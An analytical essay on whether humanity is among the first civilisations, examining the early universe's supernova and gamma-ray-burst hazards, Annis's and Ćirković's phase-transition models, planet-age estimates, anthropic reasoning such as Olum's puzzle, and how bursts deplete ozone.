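# Is humanity an early civilisation? The violent early universe, the calm recent past and observer selection

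## What it means for a civilisation to be early

Some astronomers have proposed that humanity is one of the first civilisations because the universe used to be too dangerous for one to arise sooner. Young galaxies formed stars quickly, and the most massive of these soon exploded as supernovae or, more rarely, produced gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, narrow and extremely energetic beams of radiation. Both can harm life on nearby planets, and both have become rarer as star formation has slowed. If life needs several billion quiet years to produce a species that builds telescopes, such long quiet periods may have become common only recently. The physicist James Annis proposed a version of this idea in 1999 to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no other civilisation has reached us even though the galaxy is so old.

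A civilisation is early if it arises before most of the civilisations that will ever arise, so whether it is early depends on the future as well as the past. For example, a civilisation with no predecessors and no successors would be the first but not early.

### The argument, and the evidence on each step

In *Too Early?*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the universe has grown more hospitable to life with time, because the young universe had many gamma-ray bursts and few of the heavy elements that make planets.

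1. The early universe was violent. Explosions that could harm life struck a typical planet far more often than they do now.
2. Violence delays complex life. A bad enough event sets evolution back on a planet, or ends it.
3. The calm is recent. Only in the last few billion years have planets had long undisturbed stretches.
4. So civilisations are only now becoming possible, and ours may be among the first.

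There is good evidence that the early universe was violent. Massive stars explode as supernovae within about 40 million years (Myr) of their birth, so the supernova rate closely follows the rate of star formation. According to *A Review of Galaxy Quenching* (2026), star formation climbed fast in the very early universe, peaked, and then fell slowly over roughly 10 billion years (Gyr). In *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used a computer simulation of galaxy formation to work out where habitable planets would be and how often a nearby event would kill everything on one of them. They estimated that when the universe was between about 0.6 and 1.2 Gyr old, supernovae killed everything on the average habitable planet close to once per Gyr.

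Frequent disasters could hold civilisations back. If disasters strike at random with average rate *r*, the probability that a planet avoids them for a time *t* is e^(−*rt*). At one disaster per Gyr, the chance of avoiding them for 4 Gyr, about as long as life on Earth needed to produce a civilisation, is e^(−4), or a little under 2%. This is only an illustration, because the rate did not stay that high for 4 Gyr.

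Whether it did hold them back is much less clear and depends heavily on the kind of disaster. A mass extinction is the loss of many species, from which life recovers, while a sterilisation kills all life on a planet. Some researchers suspect that a gamma-ray burst caused the late Ordovician mass extinction, about 445 Myr ago, which killed some 85% of marine species. Barnes and colleagues point out that biodiversity recovered within about 10 Myr, a minor delay on a planet that stays habitable for billions of years. Sterilisation would be a real obstacle, but in their model a supernova sterilises a planet only from within 0.3 parsecs, about one light-year, and the Sun's nearest neighbour is more than four light-years away. The 0.3-parsec limit rests on rough energy estimates, and the sterilisation rate grows with its cube, so doubling the limit would make sterilisations eight times as frequent.

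When the calm began also depends on whether we count only events that sterilise a planet or mass extinctions too. Barnes and colleagues found that for the last 5 to 6 Gyr the most likely cosmic cause of sterilisation has been a passing star disrupting a planet's orbit, at a rate of no more than about one in ten thousand per Gyr. They expect only about 0.1% of the stars in today's Milky Way to have suffered a sterilising explosion or encounter. On those figures the calm began before the Sun formed, so "recent" is a stretch. If mass extinctions count as well, the calm began later, because a burst can cause one from much farther away than it can sterilise a planet.

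The conclusion in step 4 requires both a violent past and a shortage of planets older than Earth that came through it unharmed. Whether there is such a shortage depends on when the planets formed and when the violence happened.

### A short timeline

| Time after the Big Bang | Event |
|---|---|
| about 4 Gyr | Star formation across the universe peaks |
| about 9.2 Gyr | The Sun and Earth form |
| about 9.9 Gyr | Life leaves its earliest chemical traces on Earth |
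| 13.8 Gyr | Today |
| roughly 14.8 Gyr | Earth stops being habitable for complex life |

The peak of star formation is the least certain of these dates. *Constraining Cosmological and Astrophysical Parameters with the Cosmic Star Formation History* (2026) puts it earlier, at what works out to about 2.5 Gyr after the Big Bang. *pop-cosmos* (2025), a reconstruction from a deep infrared catalogue of galaxies, puts it about 2 Gyr later than the standard picture, perhaps because infrared light reveals star formation that dust had hidden. In that reconstruction, a broad plateau of heavy star formation lasted until the universe was nearly 6 Gyr old. A later peak slightly strengthens the argument, since it moves the violent era closer to the Sun's birth.

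### Late against the past, perhaps early against the future

In 2001 the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, compared Earth's age with the ages of similar planets. He multiplied the star formation rate at each date by the fraction of new stars that could have an Earth. That fraction depends on metals, the astronomers' word for all elements heavier than helium, which dying stars build up gradually. Rocky planets can't form with too few metals, but with too many, giant planets tend to form and migrate inwards, destroying any Earths on the way. Lineweaver estimated that Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars have an average age of 6.4 ± 0.9 Gyr, which is 1.8 ± 0.9 Gyr more than Earth's, and that about 74% of them are older than Earth.

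Ćirković reports 6.4 Gyr as the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way, but it is the average age across the whole universe. Lineweaver's short companion paper, *Cosmological Constraints on Terrestrial Planet Formation*, dates the first Earth-like planets to about 2.4 Gyr after the Big Bang. It also contrasts Earth with his car, a 1970 model that was older than about 80% of the cars ever built, whereas Earth is younger than most Earth-like planets.

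Lineweaver's estimate assumed that supernovae and gamma-ray bursts matter less than metals, which is an obvious gap if cosmic violence held life back. *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, by Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, partly fills this gap by modelling the Milky Way with supernovae included and allowing 4 ± 1 Gyr for complex life to evolve. The supernova danger in the inner disc was once 20 times what Earth has faced, and the model treats most stars there as unsuitable for complex life for several billion years. Even so, about 75% of the stars suited to complex life were older than the Sun, and the average age was about 1 Gyr greater than the Sun's. Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson partly guessed the cut-off for supernova danger. They gave complex life an even chance at twice Earth's exposure and almost none at four times, but admitted that nobody knows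 how vulnerable it is, or whether a partial extinction slows evolution down or speeds it up.

Other work places Earth similarly. *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) finds that about 77% of potentially suitable stars are older than the Sun, by about 3.13 Gyr on average. The age gap is larger there because the model does not penalise old stars for being poor in metals. *Probing the Limits of Habitability* (2025), a catalogue of rocky planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water, has age estimates for 46 host stars, of which 22 are nominally older than Earth. This is weaker evidence because astronomers find such planets most easily around small, cool stars, so the catalogue reflects what telescopes can detect more than what the galaxy contains.

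Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, also found that Earth is late so far, having formed after about 80% of the Earth-like planets that now exist. They then estimated how many are still to come. By the time Earth formed, only 8% of the gas available around galaxies had turned into stars. If the rest eventually cools and forms stars too, Earth formed before at least 92% of all the Earth-like planets there will ever be. For the Milky Way and its neighbour Andromeda, which are due to merge, the figure is 61%. Most of the new planets would form 100 Gyr to 1,000 Gyr from now, and some would circle small stars that shine for far longer than the Sun will. These estimates of future planets depend on the remaining gas cooling and forming stars, which nobody can check.

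Behroozi and Peeples estimated an upper limit on the probability that humanity is the only civilisation there will ever be. Suppose every Earth-like planet has the same small chance of producing a civilisation, and Earth was the first to do so. If the universe produces *N* civilisations in all, the other *N* − 1 must come from the 92% of planets that form after Earth. The probability of this is proportional to *N* × 0.92^(*N*−1), where the factor *N* appears because any of the *N* could have been the first. Knowing almost nothing about the size of *N*, they gave each value a prior probability proportional to 1/*N*. The factors of *N* cancel and leave 0.92^(*N*−1), which adds up to 12.5 over all values of *N*. The probability that *N* = 1 is therefore 1/12.5, or 8%. This is an upper limit because *N* is more than 1 if Earth was not the first.

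The arithmetic relies on what they call the Copernican principle. If there were only ever one civilisation, it would be odd for its planet to have formed so near the start. That is an inference from humanity's own position in time, and philosophers disagree about how to make such inferences.

### Reasoning from one's own place in time

Observer selection effects are biases that arise because only places with observers can supply evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrows a fishing example in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). If you catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, with a net that lets smaller fish through, you have learned nothing about the smaller fish. Similarly, people will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely it arises elsewhere. Reasoning that takes such effects into account is called anthropic reasoning.

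Earth's lateness is partly a selection effect, as Behroozi and Peeples noticed. Humans could only work out where Earth falls in the order of planet formation after they had evolved and built telescopes, which took 4.6 Gyr. At its present rate of star formation, the Milky Way needs about 20 Gyr to double its stars, so few new planets had time to form in the meantime. Had evolution here taken 50 Gyr, astronomers would have seen many younger planets and concluded that Earth formed early.

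Whether a civilisation is early also depends on whom one counts. When Lineweaver and colleagues dropped the 4 Gyr allowance for complex life to include life of any sort, the share of suitable stars older than the Sun fell from about 75% to about 30%. Earth is therefore younger than most possible homes of complex life but older than most possible homes of microbes. The group from which you treat yourself, or your civilisation, as a random draw is called the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose it.

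There are two rules for reasoning from a reference class. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. People who accept SIA normally combine it with SSA.

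An example with civilisations instead of individual observers shows how much they differ. In universe A, 10 civilisations arise early and none later, while in universe B, 10 arise early and 990 later. You start out thinking A and B are equally likely, and then you learn that your civilisation is early.

Under SSA, with every civilisation in the reference class, a random civilisation is certain to be early in A and has a 1 in 100 chance (10 in 1,000) of being early in B. Discovering that you are early therefore favours A by 100 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to 100/101, about 99%. You should then expect almost no civilisations to come after yours. The same reasoning applied to people within the human species is the Doomsday argument. Evidence about supernovae can't help decide between A and B, because both have the same 10 early civilisations and differ only in the 990 later ones.

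SIA adds a step before that one. Universe B has 1,000 civilisations you might have belonged to and A has only 10, so the fact that yours exists favours B by 100 to 1. Learning that you are early then favours A by 100 to 1, which brings you back to 50%. The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers. *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000) gives the general calculation, which Kopf and colleagues first published in 1994. For a hypothesis with *n* observers, SIA multiplies its probability by *n*, and SSA divides it by *n* once you know your place in the order.

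This does not contradict Behroozi and Peeples, who took being early as a sign of more civilisations, because they compared different hypotheses. Their universes all have the same 92% of their planets still to form and differ only in how often a planet produces a civilisation. A and B differ in whether the future has any civilisations.

You can also get back to 50% without SIA by changing the reference class. If it contains only early civilisations, you are certain to find yourself early in both universes, so being early is no evidence about which one you are in. SIA gives 50% with either the wide or the narrow class. That robustness is attractive, but Bostrom rejects SIA because of what it implies for people who do not know their place in the order. In this example they would have to believe in universe B at odds of 100 to 1, on no evidence except that they exist.

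## The proposal that explosions delayed civilisations across the Galaxy

The Milky Way is about 10 Gyr old, but a civilisation could cross it in far less time. The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years wide, with a star every light-year or so along a path across it. If settlers need 1,000 years to reach each new star and prepare the next voyage, the crossing takes about 100 Myr, a hundredth of the Galaxy's age. In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999), Annis accepted this crossing time but questioned whether civilisations have had 10 Gyr to make the journey. He suggested that gamma-ray bursts repeatedly wiped out land animals across the whole Galaxy, so intelligence has had only the time since the last burst to evolve and spread.

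### Annis's model

Annis divided the observed rate of bursts, about 300 a year over the whole sky, among the roughly one billion galaxies in the observable universe and got one burst per galaxy about every 3 Myr. Light from distant galaxies left them billions of years ago, so this figure is an average over cosmic history, not the present rate.

The present rate should be lower, since star formation has slowed, and Annis assumed an exponential fall:

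*r*(*t*) = *r*(0) e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *t* is the time since the Big Bang and *τ* is the time in which the rate drops by a factor of e, about 2.7. Annis set *τ* at 2.5 Gyr, a value he called plausible and did not fit to data. He took the universe to be 15 Gyr old, so the rate has fallen by a factor of e^6, about 400. An average of one burst per galaxy every 3 Myr then implies an initial rate of about two per million years and a present rate of about one every 200 Myr. Annis gives 220 Myr for the present interval.

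Annis next assumed that every burst in the Galaxy causes a mass extinction on all its inhabited planets and kills most life on land. Life doesn't have to start again from single cells, so the relevant time is how long land animals need to produce intelligence. Using only Earth's history and rounding generously, he estimated this at about 200 Myr, in two stages of 100 Myr each. Evolution first has to produce a sufficiently complex type of animal, which then has to produce an intelligent species. His evidence for the first stage was brain size. Birds and mammals have about ten times as much brain as fish or reptiles of the same body mass, and dinosaurs, with brains on the reptile scale, dominated the land for 200 Myr without developing intelligence. Mammals took about 70 Myr to produce an intelligent species after the dinosaurs died out.

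On these figures, the interval between bursts (220 Myr) has only recently exceeded the time that intelligence needs (200 Myr). Annis only compared the two timescales, but his numbers also give the probability of a long enough lull. For random bursts with a mean interval of *T* Myr, the chance of 200 Myr without a burst is e^(−200/*T*).

| Time before the present | Mean interval between bursts | Chance of 200 Myr without a burst |
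|---|---|---|
| 10 Gyr | 4 Myr | about 3 in 10^22 |
| 7.5 Gyr | 11 Myr | about 1 in 100 million |
| 5 Gyr | 30 Myr | about 0.1% |
| 2.5 Gyr | 81 Myr | about 8% |
| today | 220 Myr | about 40% |

The chance of a long lull has therefore risen more than three-hundredfold since shortly before the Sun formed. This increase is the main quantitative basis for the idea that civilisations are only now becoming possible.

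However, the match between the two timescales is largely a product of the decay time, *τ*, that Annis picked. If *τ* is 5 Gyr instead of 2.5 Gyr, the average of one burst every 3 Myr implies a present interval of about 19 Myr, and the chance of a 200 Myr lull today is about 0.003%. Humanity's existence would then be a fluke, and the transition would still lie far in the future. The age of the universe matters far less. Using the modern value of 13.8 Gyr and leaving everything else unchanged gives a present interval of about 135 Myr and a 23% chance of such a lull.

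Even if 2.5 Gyr is right, the model has another problem. The chance of a lull after any one burst was small 3 Gyr ago, but there were many bursts. Summing over all of them gives an expected three or four lulls of at least 200 Myr that began more than 1 Gyr ago, and about one that began more than 2.5 Gyr ago. The odds are roughly even that the first began at least 3 Gyr ago. Any planet with land animals at that time could have produced a civilisation, which could have filled the Galaxy 100 Myr later. So the model shortens the silence that needs explaining from about 10 Gyr to about 3 Gyr, which is still thirty times as long as colonisation should take.

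The explanation works better if intelligence takes longer to evolve. Annis considered a figure of 400 Myr, about how long life has been on land, but rejected it as an overestimate. If intelligence does need that long, the expected number of long enough lulls that began more than 1 Gyr ago drops to about one half.

### Whether a burst resets the clock

Annis acknowledged that he was assuming bursts are lethal. He estimated that a burst at the centre of the Galaxy would deliver gamma rays to Earth with a tenth of the power of sunlight for a few seconds. The atmosphere would stop the gamma rays, so any harm would have to be indirect, most likely through damage to the ozone layer. If half the ozone were lost, the ultraviolet light most damaging to proteins would be about fifty times as intense at the surface.

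Later estimates of the danger are lower. In a model by Barnes and colleagues, a burst kills all life on a planet only if it occurs within about 12 parsecs (39 light-years). *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2016) argues that the Milky Way probably has far fewer bursts than simple estimates suggest, because metal-rich gas seldom produces them.

Annis's proposal would still work, though, if a mass extinction erased all of land animals' progress towards intelligence without sterilising the planet. His own account of Earth's history counts against this. He says that mammals got their chance because a mass extinction removed the dinosaurs, and he argues that the smaller members of the more complex groups tend to survive extinctions and dominate the following era. If so, complexity builds up across extinctions, and a burst might set evolution back by a few tens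 of millions of years or even speed it up. Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, support the general idea but concede much of this. They note that even the largest known extinctions of the last 540 Myr did not return life on Earth to its state before complex animals spread, and that such events may have acted as an "evolutionary pump" by opening up new ways of life.

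A defender can reply with the argument in *Astrobiological Phase Transition* (Ćirković and Vukotić, 2008) that evolution depends so much on accident that almost any diversion from the path towards intelligence would cause a huge delay. But if intelligence depends on such accidents, it may never evolve on most planets, however quiet their surroundings are, and the quiet would then explain much less.

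### Planets with synchronised clocks

Annis borrowed the term "phase transition" from physics. Water stays liquid as it cools until it reaches a threshold temperature, and then it freezes throughout. Annis suggested that bursts similarly suppressed intelligence across the Galaxy until they became rare enough, after which it could arise everywhere within a short time. He expected the Galaxy to be full of intelligent life in another 100 Myr.

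He was not the first to look for a cause that acts on the whole Galaxy at once. According to Ćirković's *Cosmic Irony*, J. N. Clarke proposed in 1981 that outbursts from the Galaxy's core devastated habitable planets, but the idea lost favour as astronomers learned more about the core.

A disaster that affects many planets at once can remove the head start of life on the older ones. If one planet is 8 Gyr old and another is 5 Gyr old, uninterrupted life on the older planet has a lead of 3 Gyr, and leads this large make the silence of the Galaxy so puzzling. But if a burst 200 Myr ago undid the progress on both, each has had only 200 Myr since then, so neither can be far ahead of the other. Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, put the error in this synchronisation at only about 10,000 years, the time radiation takes to travel between the planets.

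Ćirković and Vukotić tested the idea in a simulated Galaxy with a billion stars. They gave the planets Lineweaver's distribution of ages and made bursts occur at random, at a rate that fell by a factor of e every 5 Gyr, twice Annis's decay time. They assigned each planet a random time to produce intelligence, between 100 Myr and 100 Gyr, with every tenfold range equally likely. At each burst, every planet had a probability *Q* of having to start again. The program then counted the planets that had produced intelligence at least once.

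The number of planets that had reached intelligence rose smoothly when *Q* was small, but in steps when *Q* was close to 1, with many planets reaching it at about the same time and then a long pause. The 2007 paper reports the same pattern at *Q* = 0.99. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević, 2009) reports pauses of about 1 Gyr in a simpler version with a million planets of equal age. With large *Q*, almost no planets took much longer than Earth's 4.6 Gyr to produce intelligence, and the most common time was close to Earth's age, which was not an input to the model.

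Ćirković and colleagues used these steps against an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter that intelligence must be very rare. Carter's argument assumes that the time evolution needs is unrelated to anything astronomical, but explosions that reset evolution on many planets would link the two. They suggested that Earths may be "rare in time, not in space", with many planets now at about the same stage as ours.

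I would put less weight on the simulations than Ćirković and Vukotić do, for three reasons.

The synchronisation fails if even a few planets escape the bursts, because a civilisation from one planet can fill the Galaxy. Even at *Q* = 0.99, one burst leaves about 10 million of the billion planets untouched, and about a thousand escape three bursts in a row. The science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin has argued that an answer to Fermi's question must hold almost everywhere and almost always, and Ćirković and Vukotić agree.

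The simulation also measures how long planets took to produce intelligence after they formed, but Fermi's question depends on how long ago they produced it. A planet that formed 8 Gyr ago and needed only 2 Gyr would have had a civilisation for 6 Gyr. The absence of planets slower than Earth does not rule out such cases.

The most serious problem is that the beams are so narrow. In the model of Barnes and colleagues, a burst covers only about 1/1600 of the sky. Annis's rate for how often bursts strike a given planet already allows for this, because astronomers also see only the bursts that point at them. But each burst would hit only about one planet in 1,600, however far its lethal range extended, so planets would have separate histories with lulls at different times. Using the chances in the table above, about a million planets in a billion would have had a 200 Myr lull 5 Gyr ago, and about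 ten would have had one 7.5 Gyr ago. With so many planets, a few early civilisations are practically certain, provided that the planets with early lulls had land animals by then.

Ćirković and Vukotić treat gamma-ray bursts as a stand-in for any disaster that acts across the Galaxy and becomes rarer with time. Their other candidates include comet showers triggered by the Galaxy's gravity and climate changes as stars pass through spiral arms. These are more speculative than bursts, and different stars cross a spiral arm at different times, so the crossings would not synchronise them either.

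### Among the first, but perhaps not alone

If the phase transition happened, humanity would be among the first civilisations in the Galaxy and would probably have contemporaries. Ćirković and Vukotić derived several predictions from this. Searchers should find no ruins of civilisations much older than ours and no signals from other galaxies, where similar histories would have produced similar delays. Any civilisation they find in the Milky Way should be about as old as ours. Simple life should be common, since bursts do little harm to microbes, and the fossil record should show the risk of extinction falling with time. Ruins and signals would also be absent if humanity were alone, so not finding them is only weak evidence for the model. Finding another civilisation of similar age in the Galaxy would be much stronger evidence.

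Proposed dates for the transition differ widely. The 2008 paper states that the Galaxy had no complex life about 100 Myr ago, but "complex life" here must mean civilisations, since Earth had dinosaurs then. In the 2012 model, civilisations appeared in significant numbers much earlier, about 3 Gyr ago in the average of ten runs. This is close to the date of the first long lull in Annis's figures. The model divides the habitable ring of the Galaxy into cells that move between four states: no life, simple life, complex life and a technological civilisation. Typical waiting times, loosely based on Earth, are 1 Gyr for simple life, 3 Gyr more for complex life and 600 Myr more for technology. Civilisations can also settle neighbouring cells, and random disasters can return a cell to an earlier state.

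Even so, civilisations occupied only a small part of the simulated Galaxy at late times, which Vukotić and Ćirković take as support for a catastrophe-based answer to Fermi's question. Some of that emptiness comes from their inputs, in which a civilisation typically lasts 20 Myr before its cell falls back to simple life, while settling a given neighbouring cell takes about 110 Myr. A galaxy where civilisations die out that fast would look fairly empty with or without cosmic explosions. The phase transition had been attractive partly because it avoided such guesses about the fate of alien societies.

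Being among the first civilisations in the Galaxy would not by itself make humanity early among all those that will ever appear there. If a batch of civilisations appeared within about 100 Myr and then filled the Galaxy, leaving no room for newcomers, humanity would have hardly any predecessors or successors and would fall somewhere in the middle of the batch. It would be early only in the sense that almost everyone who will ever live in the Galaxy would live later.

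On this proposal, humanity exists during a transition that lasts perhaps 1% of the Galaxy's history. In *Cosmic Irony*, Ćirković explains this apparently remarkable coincidence as an observer selection effect. A young civilisation could not arise before the transition, because bursts would have cut its evolution short, or afterwards, because older civilisations would already occupy the available places. He compares the chance of one arising afterwards to the chance of finding an unknown Stone Age tribe in present-day Europe. This explains why a newly arisen civilisation would exist during the transition, but not why you belong to a newly arisen civilisation when large civilisations have so many more members.

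### Olum's puzzle

The physicist Ken Olum raised that problem in 2003. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* starts from the self-sampling assumption, applied only to observers who exist now. Inflation, the leading theory of the very early universe, usually produces infinite space, so civilisations of every physically possible kind exist somewhere. Some of them started billions of years before ours and have had time to fill their galaxies.

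Olum estimated that such a civilisation would have about 10^19 members, assuming that 1% of the roughly 10^11 stars in a galaxy like ours have a suitable planet with as many people as Earth. Humanity has about 10^10. Suppose that 90% of existing civilisations are small like ours and only 10% are large. If we are random observers, our chance of belonging to a small civilisation is then only about 1 in 100 million, and scientists reject theories over much smaller surprises. The chance is even smaller if some civilisations spread to other galaxies, or capture most of their stars' light and support a billion times as many people around each star.

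Olum considers ten possible solutions and finds none very satisfactory. One is to treat your civilisation, rather than yourself, as randomly selected, which would make being in a small civilisation unsurprising because nine in ten are small. Olum responds with a thought experiment that places people in groups of 10 or 1,000, with equally many groups of each size. If you take part, you should expect to be in a large group, and discussing it with your group doesn't change that.

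Another response is that only members of small civilisations worry about the question, because large ones settled it long ago. This closely resembles Ćirković's explanation of why humanity lives during the transition. Olum objects that the same reasoning would undermine ordinary science. In 2003 physicists had not yet found the Higgs particle, and they ruled out low masses for it because their experiments would very probably have detected it at those masses. If you compare yourself only with civilisations that have not found the particle, your failure to find it is no evidence about its mass. Excluding large civilisations but not those that have found the particle needs a justification, and Olum could not think of one.

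Perhaps almost no civilisations become large. For a typical observer to live in a small one, fewer than about one in a billion would have to do so, and Olum found it hard to believe that nuclear war, natural disasters and lack of interest could stop all the rest. He thought the least bad explanation was a combination of obstacles. If 10% of civilisations survive nuclear weapons, 10% of those survive the next technology, and so on, nine such obstacles reduce the proportion to one in a billion.

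A later paper, *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013), turns the puzzle into a calculation of humanity's chance of growing large. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that grow large and *R* the ratio of large to small populations. The chance of finding yourself in a civilisation that has not yet grown large is then 1/(1 + *f*(*R* − 1)), which for *f* = 0.1 and *R* = 10^9 is Olum's 1 in 100 million. But nobody knows *f*. If you start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, finding yourself in a civilisation that has not yet grown large makes small values more likely. The chance that humanity will grow large is then about 1/ln *R*, or 5% for *R* = 10^9.

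That is discouraging but hardly a paradox, and it depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Gerig and colleagues give two sets of assumptions that begin with nearly the same chance of survival but end with chances of 2% and four in a million. The shift towards pessimism disappears under the self-indication assumption, about which the three researchers disagree.

### Ćirković's reply and a numerical test

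Ćirković wrote *Too Early?* as an answer to Olum. He thought that Olum had left out time, and that the correct statement was "Infinitesimally few civilizations have become large so far". The early universe was hostile, so large civilisations have not yet had a chance to form. He expressed this in a formula for the probability that a small civilisation has become a large one:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀[1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)]

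Here *t* is the time since galaxies formed, *p*₀ is the probability once the universe has calmed down, and *τ* is the timescale on which hostile conditions fade. When *t* is much smaller than *τ*, exp(−*t*/*τ*) is close to 1 and *p*(*t*) is close to zero. Ćirković concluded that nearly all observers live in large civilisations, or *p*₀ is nearly zero, or exp(−*t*/*τ*) is nearly 1, and he chose the last.

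He did not work out how near to 1 it has to be. With Olum's populations, at least half of all observers live in small civilisations only if *p*(*t*) is below about 10^−9. If *p*₀ is 0.1, 1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*) must be below about 10^−8, so *τ* must be at least about 10^8 times *t*. In the following figures, *t* is 13.8 Gyr, the age of the universe.

| Hostility timescale *τ* | Civilisations that have become large | Observers in small civilisations |
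|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Gyr (Annis's decay time) | 10% | 9 in a billion |
| 5 Gyr (Ćirković and Vukotić's) | 9.4% | 10 in a billion |
| 138 Gyr | 1% | 100 in a billion |
| 13,800 Gyr | 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.4 billion Gyr | 1 in a billion | one half |

A decline in gamma-ray bursts over a few billion years therefore raises the proportion of observers in small civilisations only from 9 in a billion to 10 in a billion. The formula rises too gradually to make a larger difference, because some civilisations can grow even when the universe has only just begun to calm down, and each of those has more observers than a billion small ones.

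Ćirković allowed for several steps, each with its own timescale, and claimed that one *τ* much longer than *t* would be enough. That works if *τ* is 100 million times *t*. With less extreme timescales, more steps are needed. If each *τ* is ten times the age of the universe, it takes eight steps, and if each *τ* equals the age of the universe, it takes about forty. Eight factors of roughly 10%, together with a *p*₀ of 10%, are equivalent to Olum's nine filters.

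The steps would also have to come between a civilisation like ours and one that fills a galaxy, because only obstacles there can change the ratio of small civilisations to large ones. Ćirković's examples include earlier steps, from simple to complex life and from complex life to intelligence. Obstacles to those steps make small and large civilisations rarer in the same proportion. Annis himself thought that bursts were unlikely to kill an advanced civilisation.

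A sharp threshold might rescue the reply. If bursts prevented every civilisation from arising until, say, the last 100 Myr, all civilisations would be young and none would have had time to fill a galaxy. This is the strictest form of the phase transition, and it would have to hold almost without exception in every galaxy. If even one civilisation in a billion had started early enough to grow large, it would have as many members as all the small ones combined. On Annis's figures, the chance of a burst-free 200 Myr was as low as 1 in 100 million only until about 7.5 Gyr ago, and it is now close to 50%. Ćirković and Vukotić admitted in 2008 that it was unclear how far their model helped with Olum's puzzle.

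Even a perfect threshold would solve the puzzle only if we compare ourselves with observers who have lived up to now. Olum considered counting everyone who will ever live and found that this made the puzzle worse, because large civilisations keep growing. The problem is especially severe for the phase transition, which predicts that the Galaxy will soon hold something like 10^19 people and could stay full for billions of years. Ćirković accepts that the problem will return in the distant future, but he leaves out future observers because we know which epoch we live in. We also know that our civilisation is small. If we may use what we know about ourselves to narrow the comparison, we could leave out large civilisations too, and the puzzle would disappear without gamma-ray bursts.

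## How dangerous gamma-ray bursts have been to life on Earth

Annis assumed that every gamma-ray burst in the Galaxy kills most land animals on every inhabited planet in it. Researchers have since simulated what a burst does to an atmosphere like Earth's and estimated how often one strikes. Their results suggest that bursts can endanger animals but slow evolution much less than Annis's argument requires.

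### How a burst harms a planet

The atmosphere absorbs a burst's gamma rays about 30 km up, in the stratosphere, which also holds most of the planet's ozone. Ozone blocks about 90% of the Sun's UVB, a band of ultraviolet light that damages DNA. Thomas, Jackman and colleagues were the first to simulate how a burst in the Milky Way would deplete this ozone, in *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst*.

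1. Gamma rays split nitrogen molecules (N₂) into single atoms.
2. These atoms react with oxygen to make nitric oxide (NO).
3. Nitric oxide takes an atom from ozone: NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂.
4. The resulting nitrogen dioxide meets a free oxygen atom and turns back into nitric oxide: NO₂ + O → NO + O₂.

Steps 3 and 4 use up ozone but regenerate the nitric oxide, so one molecule can destroy ozone repeatedly. This continues until the nitrogen oxides sink into the lower atmosphere and rain washes them out, which takes years. The ozone layer needs about a decade to recover fully.

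Most of the harm comes from sunlight passing through an ozone layer thinned by the burst. The burst also causes a flash of UVB at the surface, about seven times as strong as on a bright sunny day, but it lasts only about ten seconds.

Researchers measure the strength of a burst at a planet by its fluence, the energy received per unit area. A typical burst 2 kiloparsecs (kpc) away, or 6,500 light-years, delivers 100 kJ/m². Sunlight delivers that much energy to the top of the atmosphere in just over a minute but, unlike gamma rays, does not break up nitrogen molecules.

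In *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth*, Thomas, Melott and colleagues repeated the simulation for bursts of different strengths, seasons and latitudes. The global figures below are for a burst over the equator in March.

| Fluence | Distance of a typical burst | Ozone lost at a height of 32 km after one month | Greatest global loss, all heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kJ/m² | 6.5 kpc | 64% | about 16% |
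| 100 kJ/m² | 2 kpc | 91% | 36% |
| 1,000 kJ/m² | 0.6 kpc | 98% | 65% |

Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, quote losses of 68%, 91% and 98% of the ozone layer for three bursts of increasing strength. The simulation behind these figures gives 64%, not 68%, for the weakest burst, and all three figures apply only at an altitude of 32 km. The loss over the whole atmosphere is much smaller, and a tenfold increase in fluence only about doubles it. One reason is that when ozone thins out high up, ultraviolet light reaches deeper into the atmosphere and makes new ozone there.

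A gamma-ray burst that delivers 100 kJ/m² to Earth can remove more than half the ozone at some latitudes. Halving the ozone roughly triples the UVB at the surface, and UVB increases of 10–30% can kill many organisms, including phytoplankton, the drifting microbes and algae that feed most life in the ocean. Early papers therefore predicted that a burst would make the marine food chain collapse.

Later work weakens that expectation. Thomas, Neale and Snyder (2015), in *Solar irradiance changes and photobiological effects at Earth's surface*, found that earlier calculations had overestimated UVB by up to a factor of two, although their estimate of the relative increase in DNA damage was still sound. The harm also varied widely between organisms. The radiation that inhibits photosynthesis rose up to fivefold for Antarctic phytoplankton but less than twofold for one species of dinoflagellate,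 another kind of plankton.

Neale and Thomas (2016), in *Solar irradiance changes and phytoplankton productivity in Earth's ocean*, modelled photosynthesis at different depths in the two groups of microbes that dominate the central oceans. After a 100 kJ/m² burst, photosynthesis fell by at most 2–3% over the full depth that light reaches, and by 5–7% in the surface layer. Most of the inhibition in these microbes comes from wavelengths longer than UVB, and ozone loss affects those wavelengths much less. A drop that small would hardly starve marine life. However, the model covers only photosynthesis, and UVB can also kill eggs and larvae near the surface. Land plants and animals have no water to shield them.

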